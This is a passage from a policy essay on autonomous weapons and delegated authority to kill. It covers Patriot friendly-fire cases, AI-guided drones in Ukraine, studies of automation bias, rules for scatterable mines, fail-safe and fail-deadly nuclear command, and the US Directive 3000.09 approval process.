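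The battery also had poor communications. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to the wider picture of the airspace. It also lacked one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. The crew still had permission to fire, but they did not receive information that might have stopped them. A fail-deadly drone that goes on attacking after jamming is in much the same position, but it has no crew who might reconsider.

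US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. This finding offers little reassurance, because the British inquiry counted those rules among the causes.

After the Tornado was shot down, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq, when a false missile track appeared. Investigators later attributed it to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the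 batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, one of the pilots.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's account, in which an officer got ready to decide and the machine fired. In the summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports seemed to confirm one another, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's team had read documents from the boards of inquiry, but his account dates from 14 years later and he had long argued against automatic mode. Central Command's version is closer to the event but does not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile. If Hawley is right, a safeguard turned into an approval because the officer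 did not know, or forgot, which mode the batteries were in.

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the campaign, and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. Both figures are fair, and they differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, a similar imbalance to that between the trucks and the launchers they were mistaken for. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas did any damage, but it still recommended giving operators more control.

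A more recent case may be the friendly fire that brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, without deaths. Early reports disagreed on whether a Kuwaiti Patriot battery or a Kuwaiti fighter was to blame, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). This is too little evidence to count the incident as a failure of automation.

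### Finishing an attack that a person chose

In Ukraine, the common form of autonomy is much narrower. Under terminal guidance, also called last-mile autonomy, a pilot flies the drone and picks a target, and software steers the drone through the final stretch. If jamming cuts the link after the software has locked onto the target, the drone completes the attack.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software takes over a drone for the last 500 metres of its flight to a target. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash on the monitor that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew itself to the car.

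At 100 kilometres an hour, 500 metres takes 18 seconds. With the invented civilian arrival rates used earlier, the chance that no new civilian arrives in that time is 99 percent at the edge of a village and 74 percent on a town street. So the pilot's judgement usually still holds at impact, though much less reliably in a town.

Both sides now use terminal guidance routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but the increase is hard to interpret without a starting number. The Fourth Law says its module, which costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times. This is the seller's own figure, and it doesn't show how often the module hits the wrong target.

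These drones can be hard to tell from autonomous ones. The Hindustan Times notes that the airframe, camera and computer can be identical, and that the difference is in the software and in whether a person made the final choice. Footage of a drone diving on a truck would look the same either way.

### Drones that reportedly chose for themselves

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone, a Molniya, flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. It missed the petrol station it was heading for, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In an investigation published on 24 August, the New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*).

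None of the drones in the group was transmitting radio signals, and those recovered carried cameras but no antennas for an operator. In the wreckage, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Their contents were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drones on course and the code listing the kinds of object they were trained to attack, such as propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

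Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its product, which supports the hardware claim. The interpretation of the software rests on Ukrainian officials and experts, who may well be right but belong to one side of the war. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed people does not appear in the article. Other coverage, such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), repeats the Times's finding without independently confirming it.

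The code shows what the drone could recognise and the terrain images show how it navigated, but neither shows which object it had chosen when it hit the wall, so the Times writes that the target was "most likely" propane tanks. The drone had no link to an operator, so nobody received video and there were no commands to log. An onboard recording might identify the target, if the drone made one and it survived.

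The reports also leave unclear what the operators authorised. Kramer writes that they programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it would choose the exact target. The Hindustan Times says they sent it to an area without designating a target. Under the US directive, if operators selected the tanks at one station and the software could attack nothing else, the tanks might count as a specific target group and the attack as semi-autonomous, even with no antenna. If the drone would have dived on any propane tank it met on the way, the operators had approved a class of target and the drone was autonomous.

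In either case, the deaths are weak evidence that machines choose targets badly. People sent an explosive drone at a petrol station beside an apartment building, and local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these tests at civilian objects. The drone then failed to reach the target it had selected, and one flying to fixed coordinates might have hit the same wall. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, gives a better reason to doubt machine targeting. According to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), he says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, though he gives no rate.

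The Russian drone was probably not the first autonomous weapon to kill in this war. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test from about mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar in the east. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. That approval was about as broad as possible. The drones were designed to cut their own communications link before searching, in what the developers called "Terminator mode", so Russian jamming did not cause the loss of contact.

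The claim that autonomous drones chose and killed two soldiers in Ukraine comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it. A developer has a commercial interest in making such a claim, although admitting to unsupervised killing is an unusual way to promote a product. Outsiders would need the drones' software, their camera recordings and some evidence from the ground to establish that the machines chose the two soldiers and encountered no civilians. The former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has separately said that Ukraine is testing self-targeting systems in Russian-held Crimea. Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from those attacks.

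Claims of a first autonomous killing date back to fighting in Libya in 2020. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted retreating troops with drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. The panel described the munitions as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. But it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer denied that the weapon attacks without an operator's decision, so the episode is weak evidence of autonomous killing.

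### How readily people approve what a machine recommends

Requiring a person to confirm each attack is a safeguard only if that person sometimes refuses. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain it. Its team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the results.

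Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but the warning never properly reached crews. Their training drilled routines, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training. Hawley calls the result automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on a machine, and mostly blames the people who designed the system, its procedures and its training.

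This was a study of two disasters, with no comparison group of crews who had doubted the machine and held fire. It can explain how the shootdowns happened, but not how often a crew would wave through a bad recommendation. Experiments can get at that, though with less realistic stakes:

- Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), gave students a simulated flying task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to flag, and followed wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.
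- Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), ran two experiments with more than 500 people, who sorted images into enemies and civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed themselves in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.
- Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most.

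The robot experiment is the most worrying, because people took the robot's advice even though it was random. But the participants were not trained crews, they risked nothing, and they had no past experience with the robot to teach them that it was useless. A drone pilot who has repeatedly watched software mistake haystacks for tanks may be harder to persuade. The Patriot crews, however, were professionals, and they believed the software when their own lives seemed to depend on the answer. Horowitz and Kahn's result suggests that a short course on AI could make an operator more trusting, so training probably has to include cases where the machine is wrong.

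The same problem can arise in terminal guidance. A module now on sale for the Ukrainian Kolibri drone draws a rectangle around possible targets and, once the operator confirms one, guides the drone to it even if the link then fails, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*. The manufacturer's product owner says it highlights targets a pilot might otherwise miss. But a tired pilot could mistake a farm truck for a target because the module has highlighted it. The useful figures would be how often pilots reject a highlighted target and how often they are right to.

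### Which question each case bears on

| Case | Permission in force | State of the link | Evidence | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, March 2003 | Standing rules for self-defence against anti-radiation missiles | Voice relay to headquarters, no data link | Strong: official inquiries, wreckage, witnesses | Poor supervision, and partly loss of contact |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | Disputed: an order to fire, or an order to get ready with the system in automatic mode | Batteries and command centre in touch | Good on the outcome, disputed on the order | Poor supervision |
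| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | A pilot's choice of one target | May fail after the lock | Good that it works, poor on errors | Loss of contact |
| Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | Destroy everything encountered | Cut on purpose | Weak: one developer's account | Advance approval |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station, or any object of a learned type nearby | None from launch | Fair on the hardware, thinner on the target choice | Advance approval |

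Libya is missing from the table because nobody has established what permission the weapons had or whether they used it.

None of these cases tests advance approval as its defenders describe it, in which a commander with good information about civilians approves a class of military target within a set area and time. At Chasiv Yar the reported order had almost no limits, and at Zaporizhzhia the target was apparently civilian, so neither case can show whether a careful approval stays sound for an hour. Neither case shows a supervised drone finding new targets after enemy jamming cuts it off, which is the situation fail-deadly settings exist for. Nobody has published a count of such searches that includes those in which the drone rightly attacked nothing, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

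The evidence may get worse. Investigators could read the Zaporizhzhia drones' software only because some of the drones failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. Russia could easily encrypt the computers in future drones, and the next investigators might then recover a camera and a circuit board but be unable to tell who or what chose the target.

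## How authority was assigned for scatterable mines and nuclear weapons

Armed forces had to decide who could authorise unsupervised killing long before armed drones existed. Soldiers who lay a minefield have usually left by the time somebody drives into it, and the crew of a missile submarine may have to act after its government no longer exists. For both mines and nuclear weapons, states wrote down in advance who could authorise their use and how far down the chain of command that authority could be delegated.

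The US directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, and the specialists whom Deveraux quotes disagree about whether mines count as autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre argues that a mine cannot manoeuvre or search, so it has very limited means of "deciding" whether to fire. T. X. Hammes, who writes about future warfare, calls mines essentially autonomous because they kill people without another human making that decision. The Mk 60 CAPTOR, an American Cold War naval mine, undermines Scharre's distinction. It lay on the seabed, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a torpedo at any submarine it classified as a target. On the question of authority, Hammes has the better argument, because the commander who approves a minefield chooses its place, kind of trigger and duration, and then has no say in who sets it off.

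### Who may order scatterable mines

Soldiers bury ordinary mines by hand or with a machine. Aircraft, artillery and trucks scatter scatterable mines over the surface, so a unit can close a road within minutes, even deep in enemy territory. American scatterable mines destroy themselves after a preset time of four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to *JP 3-15* (2016), the US joint manual on obstacles and mines. Soldiers can record the position of a scattered minefield to within ten metres, but not the position of each mine.

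A battalion that blocks a road today may trap another battalion that needs it tomorrow. The US Army therefore treats the right to lay these mines as something a senior commander holds and may lend out. Under Army doctrine from 1998, that person was the corps commander, normally a lieutenant general with several divisions. The permitted delegation depended on the type of mine:

| How the mines arrive | Self-destruct time | Who holds the authority | How far down it may go |
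|---|---|---|---|
| Truck or artillery | More than 24 hours | Corps commander | Division, then brigade |
| Truck or artillery | 24 hours or less | Corps commander | Division, brigade, then battalion |
| Jet aircraft (the Gator system) | Any | Corps or a higher headquarters, depending on who assigns the aircraft | Normally no further |
| Helicopter (the Volcano system) | Any | Delegated by the corps commander | Normally no lower than the commander of the helicopters |
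| Portable dispenser, for a unit's own protection | Four hours, which the operator can extend | Usually the company or base commander | Not applicable |

A unit also needs more than one approval. *Scatterable Minefield Request*, a page on the unofficial soldiers' website Army Study Guide, explains that permission to plan a minefield does not include permission to lay it. That second permission normally comes when the higher commander acknowledges and approves a warning message that the unit sends 30 minutes beforehand. The joint manual also requires approval from the commander in whose area the mines will land, because that commander's troops will have to work around them.

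These commanders also approve the mines' self-destruct time. *JP 3-15* warns that a wrong setting can disrupt the timing of friendly operations or cause friendly casualties. If a division plans to counterattack through a valley at dawn, a minefield laid there at dusk helps if it lasts four hours but blocks the division's own advance if it lasts 48.

### Whether authority rises with the time a mine stays lethal

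The level of command required rises with a minefield's duration only when trucks or artillery lay the mines. A battalion commander may then receive authority over a minefield that lasts four hours, but authority over one that lasts 48 hours or 15 days must stay with a brigade or above. Gator mines, which jets drop, need authority from a corps or higher headquarters even when set for four hours.

Reach and control explain the other assignments in the table. A jet can drop mines far beyond the area that a battalion can see or is responsible for, so the authority belongs to a headquarters that watches the whole area. The portable dispenser, which is about the size of a suitcase, covers ground near the unit that uses it, and an operator can detonate its mines by radio. A company commander, with perhaps 150 soldiers, can therefore have the authority.

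An autonomous attack drone combines features that the Army kept separate. It may fly for only a few hours, like the shortest-lived mines, but it has the reach of an aircraft, and nobody can switch it off when its communications are jammed. By the logic of the mine rules, its short life alone would be a poor reason to give a battalion authority over it. Deveraux nevertheless sees these rules as a model for autonomous weapons.

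The 15-day setting also lasts far longer than a commander can foresee. At the invented rate of one civilian arrival a day at a desert site, the chance that nobody has arrived is 85 percent after four hours, 14 percent after 48 hours and about one in three million after 15 days. Anti-tank mines normally need a vehicle to set them off, so an arrival doesn't necessarily mean a death, but a commander can't justify approving a 15-day minefield by expecting the area to stay empty.

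Mine law therefore requires other protections. The United States has accepted a protocol under which its forces must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit, record where the mines are, and deal with them promptly after active hostilities end. Fences and signs can keep people out of a minefield for two weeks, but there is nothing to fence when the weapon is a drone over a valley that may be 20 kilometres long.

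Deveraux imagines combining the two weapons in an aerial minefield, in which armed drones circle over a marked area or supply route and attack only certain vehicles. Operators could switch it off to let friendly or neutral traffic pass, then move the same drones elsewhere. That would improve on a mine as long as the radio works. But Deveraux would also let the drones continue on their own if communications degraded. Nobody could then switch the minefield off, though the drones could still distinguish a tank from a bus most of the time.

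### The policy above the manuals

The Army's table sets which level of command may lay a minefield once mines are permitted. Whether they are permitted has changed with the president. The Obama administration confined anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), from Donald Trump's first term, lifted that limit and let combatant commanders approve their use. Joe Biden restored the limit in 2022, according to TRT World's *White House announces US to limit use of anti-personnel landmines*.

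Trump rescinded Biden's policy, and in December 2025 the Department of War (2025) issued interim rules that closely follow those of 2020. Combatant commanders approve the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances" and notify the Secretary as soon as practicable afterwards, through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The rules set no express geographic limits. Every activated mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup feature that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. The rules have no provision on whether combatant commanders may delegate their approval. They also don't vary the level of authority with how long the mines stay active, so authority for a four-hour minefield rests initially with the same four-star commander as authority for a 30-day one.

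Pete Hegseth, who signed the memo, wanted a recommended replacement within 90 days, by early March 2026. The interim rules apply until he signs one. In the memo, he expects the replacement to have no geographic limits and to give authority to the combatant commanders.

That same month, images from the southern suburbs of Shiraz, Iran, appeared to show American anti-tank mines. CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz* reported that Bellingcat, an open-source research group, had identified the mines, but CBS could not verify the images. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026), the mines lay near a missile base that American forces had already struck. Iranian media reported several deaths. The dead included a man who picked up a mine that had landed near his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons':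 Evidence Reveals US May Be Dropping Landmines on Iran* (2026). Later in the year, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines still wrote only that US forces "may have used" the mines, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

If the identification is right, the interim rules left this decision to the head of Central Command or someone above him. The self-destruct setting would then be important to an investigator, because a mine set for four hours that kills someone the next morning has malfunctioned, while one set for 15 days is still within the time its commander approved. Under the joint manual, troops should expect unexploded mines in a scattered minefield even after the self-destruct time has passed.

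The Army is trying to give commanders more control over mines after they are in place. The joint manual describes Spider, a set of munitions that a soldier controls remotely and can switch off and on again to let friendly troops through. In 2023 briefing slides, Armstrong, an officer at Army Futures Command, listed planned replacements for the old scatterable mines, with features including the same three self-destruct times and a command that destroys or deactivates the munitions. Mine-laying is also becoming more remote. Chambers (2026), in *Warfighter milestone*, reports that soldiers in Michigan fired an "Autonomous Volcano" dispenser by remote control for the first time in May 2026. The dispenser, which can lay up to 960 mines, fired on the soldiers' command despite its name.

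Explosives on a bridge raise the question of lost contact more directly. The joint manual distinguishes obstacles that troops may blow up as soon as they are ready from "reserved" ones, which wait for an order from the commander who designated them. Because the enemy may reach a reserved bridge when the officer guarding it has lost contact with the commander, NATO's standard orders for that officer include two emergency instructions, one of which the commander strikes out. The first forbids the officer to fire the explosives without the order, and the second tells the officer to fire them if the enemy is about to capture the bridge. A named commander therefore chooses in writing between fail-safe and a limited form of fail-deadly, and a person on the spot carries out the choice.

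### Bombers that turned back

Engineers had long used "fail-safe" for machines that stop harmlessly when something breaks, such as a train whose brakes clamp on if the air pressure drops. American nuclear bombers made the term famous. In the 1950s the US Air Force feared that a surprise Soviet attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, but it could not start a war over every odd radar reading. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed a solution that Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, adopted.

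On a warning, the bombers took off and flew towards the Soviet Union to a set point outside its territory. There they turned back unless they had received a coded order to continue, which the crew had to authenticate. If the radio failed, the crew received no order and went home. The Air Force later preferred the name "positive control", because an attack needed a positive order.

Critics of fail-safe drones point out that a jammer can protect the enemy. The same objection applied to the bombers, because an attacker who destroyed Washington or blocked the radio could have kept them from getting the order to attack. The Air Force responded mainly by adding ways to send that order. From February 1961 until 1990 it kept a general in the air around the clock aboard a flying command post, and it built rockets that could broadcast launch orders from high above the earth. These measures were expensive,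 but they made sense for a force whose failure could have meant losing the country.

Strategic Air Command kept some armed bombers in the air at all times until 1968. Although the bombers were fail-safe, crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. None of the weapons produced a nuclear explosion.

The bomber procedure relied on disciplined crews, while coded locks added a physical restraint. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. The locks were fail-safe because a unit could not arm its weapon without a code held by a higher authority, even if it had lost all contact and its commander was sure that war had begun.

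A coded lock works only if people use it properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, because it worried more about a launch order failing than about an unauthorised launch. The Air Force has denied ever using such a code. If Blair was right, officers defeated a fail-safe device without changing any hardware, and a software setting used as a safeguard could be defeated in the same way.

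### Authority that passed on when contact was lost

Fail-deadly nuclear arrangements work the other way round, and are meant to persuade an enemy that killing the leaders would not prevent retaliation. Three governments adopted versions of them:

| Arrangement | Who decided in advance | What passed the authority on | Whether a person still had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's authorisations, from the 1950s | The president | An attack, with no time or no means to get a decision from the president | Yes: a senior commander, then the crews |
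| Perimeter, Soviet Union, from 1985 | The leadership, by activating the system in a crisis | Signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and lost contact with the leadership | Yes, by the best accounts: duty officers in a bunker |
| Letters of last resort, Britain | The prime minister | The destruction of the government, as the submarine's captain judges it | Yes: the captain and crew |

President Dwight Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders permission to use nuclear weapons if the country or its forces came under attack and urgency clearly ruled out a decision by the president. He approved the policy in 1957 and detailed instructions in 1959. The papers remained secret for decades, until the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, obtained and published them. They show that he accepted the need but worried that someone down the chain of command might do something foolish.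 In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president.

Bundy's warning shows how broad the condition was. A failed telephone exchange could break the link to Washington without any enemy action, and the commander would then judge both the attack and the urgency. The authorisations remained in force after Eisenhower left office, and the plans behind them became outdated. Until October 1968, if the president was dead or missing, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked and even if the attack was conventional. Lyndon Johnson then approved changes that allowed a more limited response.

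The Soviet Union's Perimeter system went on duty in January 1985. The fullest account in English is David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems. Leaders who feared an attack could activate the system, which then monitored sensors for light, shock and radiation from nuclear explosions and checked whether links to the leadership still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. That crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

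According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the leadership did not adopt it. Yarynich saw Perimeter as a restraint because a leader with an ambiguous warning and ten minutes to decide could switch it on and wait, instead of launching at what might be a false alarm. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. Outsiders cannot check whether the bunker crew is still part of it.

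Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. A captain opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The checks reportedly include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the usual options as retaliating, not retaliating, using the captain's own judgement, or joining an ally's command. The letter can therefore be fail-safe or fail-deadly, and only the prime minister knows which. The submarines can fire without a code from ashore, so an order not to retaliate would depend on the crew's obedience.

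Loss of contact alone was never enough to start an attack under these arrangements. Perimeter also required explosions, Eisenhower's commanders could act only if there was an attack, and a British captain has to make several checks before opening the safe. Submarines routinely go weeks without sending messages, so a rule that treated silence alone as a signal to attack could have started one by mistake.

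### Promises to keep a human in nuclear decisions

The United States stated in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In February 2023, the United States asked other states for the same commitment in a draft declaration on military AI, but the version that states endorsed that November left it out.

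On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such pledge China had made jointly with Washington. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. In December 2024, the US Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that positive human actions are needed to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

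The statute is the more durable of the two American commitments because it stays in force until Congress changes it, although it carries no penalty and sets no technical standard. The Lima statement was a political undertaking with no means of verification, made by a president who left office two months later.

None of this rules out approval in advance. Eisenhower's commanders, the Soviet bunker crew and the British captains are all human, so each arrangement could meet a promise of human control over the decision to fire. The promises exclude software that takes the decision alone, but they don't specify how much software may shape what the human sees. An officer with four minutes to act and one AI-generated warning on the screen may be little better placed to make that decision than the Patriot crews of 2003.

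### Where the comparison with autonomous weapons holds and fails

The most useful parallel is that a named senior person chose the behaviour before contact was lost. A prime minister must decide what a submarine will do if contact is lost, and cannot rely on a manufacturer's default. The 1968 instructions are also a warning for any fleet that stores old attack orders in software, since nobody may notice that the reasons for an order no longer apply.

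Nuclear fail-deadly arrangements are more cautious about the choice of target than the term suggests. Staff officers select targets for long-range missiles beforehand, so Perimeter and the British letters mostly delegate only the decision to fire, much as a drone might complete an attack that a person has already chosen. Eisenhower's authorisations went further, because a commander could use the weapons against whatever enemy force was attacking. A fail-deadly drone goes further still by leaving the choice of target to software. When contact with the leadership fails, a nuclear command passes authority to a person who can refuse to fire, but the drone has no such person.

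The cases also differ in scale. A British prime minister writes only four letters of last resort and can spend an evening on them. An army that launches 1,000 drones a day cannot get a head of government to consider each one, so either lower ranks get the authority or a senior official approves a general rule. The number of launches also changes what error rate is tolerable. Suppose a drone makes a wrong attack once in 1,000 flights. The army would make one such mistake a day, which is bad but comparable with other errors in a large war. If a nuclear force ran the same risk at each ambiguous loss of contact, and contact was lost this way once a week for 40 years, it would fire by mistake about twice.

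This difference in scale justifies protecting nuclear weapons with flying command posts and locks that would be excessive for a cheap drone. But some of this protection is easy to provide in software. The software could prevent a drone from arming without a cryptographic key that expires at 15:00, much as a scatterable mine has its own timer. The key would keep a captured or stolen drone from attacking after that time, but it would not prevent a drone from mistaking a truck for a launcher at 14:30.

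The nuclear analogy is weakest on deterrence. States build fail-deadly nuclear forces hoping never to use them, and those forces succeed if no enemy tests them. Armed forces want fail-deadly drones so that they can hit targets despite the jamming they expect every day. A commander who cites nuclear-armed submarines to defend a fail-deadly drone is applying an argument about preventing war to a weapon meant for fighting one. Fail-deadly drones do have a small deterrent effect, since an enemy who knows that jamming will not stop them has less reason to spend money on jammers.

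These arrangements can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could do little to deter an American attack until Blair described it publicly in 1993. Eisenhower's authorisations were secret too. Britain publicises the existence of its letters but hides their contents, which is enough to make an attacker uncertain. Minefields also work better when the enemy knows about them. *JP 3-15* notes that both sides usually know where they are, and that the mere suspicion of mines can disrupt enemy planning more than the actual threat.

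A state with fail-deadly drones could copy Britain by announcing that jamming will not end an attack while keeping the areas, hours and target types secret. If the enemy learned that the drones would hunt launchers in one valley until 15:00, it would keep the launchers under cover until then or move them to another valley. But families in the valley need the same information beforehand. The mine rules give priority to warning civilians, even though the enemy will hear the warning too. That does little military harm because a known minefield still blocks the road, whereas a drone patrol that the enemy knows about may find nothing to attack.

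## Who may authorise each behaviour in the United States

No public American rule appears to specify who may authorise what an autonomous weapon does after it loses contact with its operators. By comparison, the US Army has published which commanders may order a scatterable minefield and how far down they may delegate that power. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets out which weapons may have a fail-deadly setting and whose approval they need, but who may switch that setting on has to be inferred from the directive and the ordinary rules of the chain of command.

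### The sentence that disappeared in 2023

The first version of the directive, from November 2012, explicitly required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. Such a weapon could be fail-safe or could complete an attack the operator had already chosen, but it could not be fail-deadly.

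The 2023 version, still the latest public one, does not contain that sentence. Its closest equivalent requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do this must end the attack or obtain operator input before continuing.

The 2012 version's narrower rule covered only time and required the weapon to "seek" input, which a jammed drone can do without receiving any. The newer wording requires the weapon to obtain input, so a jammed drone has to stop.

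But the drone has to stop only if it cannot keep within its limits, and the rule does not mention loss of contact. If an order runs until 15:00 and the link fails at 14:20, nothing in this rule stops the drone from attacking in between, as long as its clock and navigation work. It must stop at 15:00, or earlier if it can no longer determine whether it is over the valley. If the commander had made a working link one of the limits, the drone would have had to stop at 14:20. So under the 2023 text, whoever writes the limits also chooses between fail-safe and fail-deadly behaviour.

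The rule's text does not require a weapon that cannot get guidance to destroy itself or return to base, though Deveraux reads it that way and considers this an extra burden on units with poor communications. A drone that ends its attack and circles until the link returns has complied, and a drone still within its limits needs no guidance.

The glossary does not make fail-safe behaviour the default either. The Department of Defense expects designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, including failure caused by jamming. But the glossary defines minimising as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

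Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the update, described the changes to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. He was mostly right about the removal of the 2012 sentence, which forbade a semi-autonomous weapon to start choosing targets when its link failed. The definitions still impose much of the same restriction. A drone that behaves this way is an autonomous weapon in that mode, and the Department of Defense requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The 2023 text therefore allows the behaviour if senior officials approve the weapon as an autonomous one.

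The change had a drawback, because the 2012 sentence governed how engineers built the weapon, while the 2023 category depends on how people intend to use it. Tan observes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. For example, a drone's software might be able to hunt for targets while its manual tells crews to leave that function off. Under the 2012 sentence, its makers had to ensure that it would not start hunting after losing its link. Under the 2023 category, it is enough that nobody intends the drone to do so. In 2025, a drone boat capsized a towboat in California after an operator switched on its autonomy mode by accident, so unintended activation is a real possibility.

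The 2023 text also drops the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023), but it defines an operator as a person, so a supervising program on board could not supply the missing input.

### Who reviews a fail-deadly weapon

A fail-deadly weapon is an autonomous weapon, so it needs senior review unless an exemption covers it. Three officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Two officials are in both groups.

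| Stage | Who must approve | Checks that bear on lost contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgment. The weapon will end an attack or obtain operator input if it cannot keep within its limits. Its way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to everything else. Lawyers have done a preliminary review. |
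| Before fielding | The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including enemy action. Engineers can reprogram it quickly. Somebody will monitor it for changes that could make it fail. Lawyers have done the full review. |

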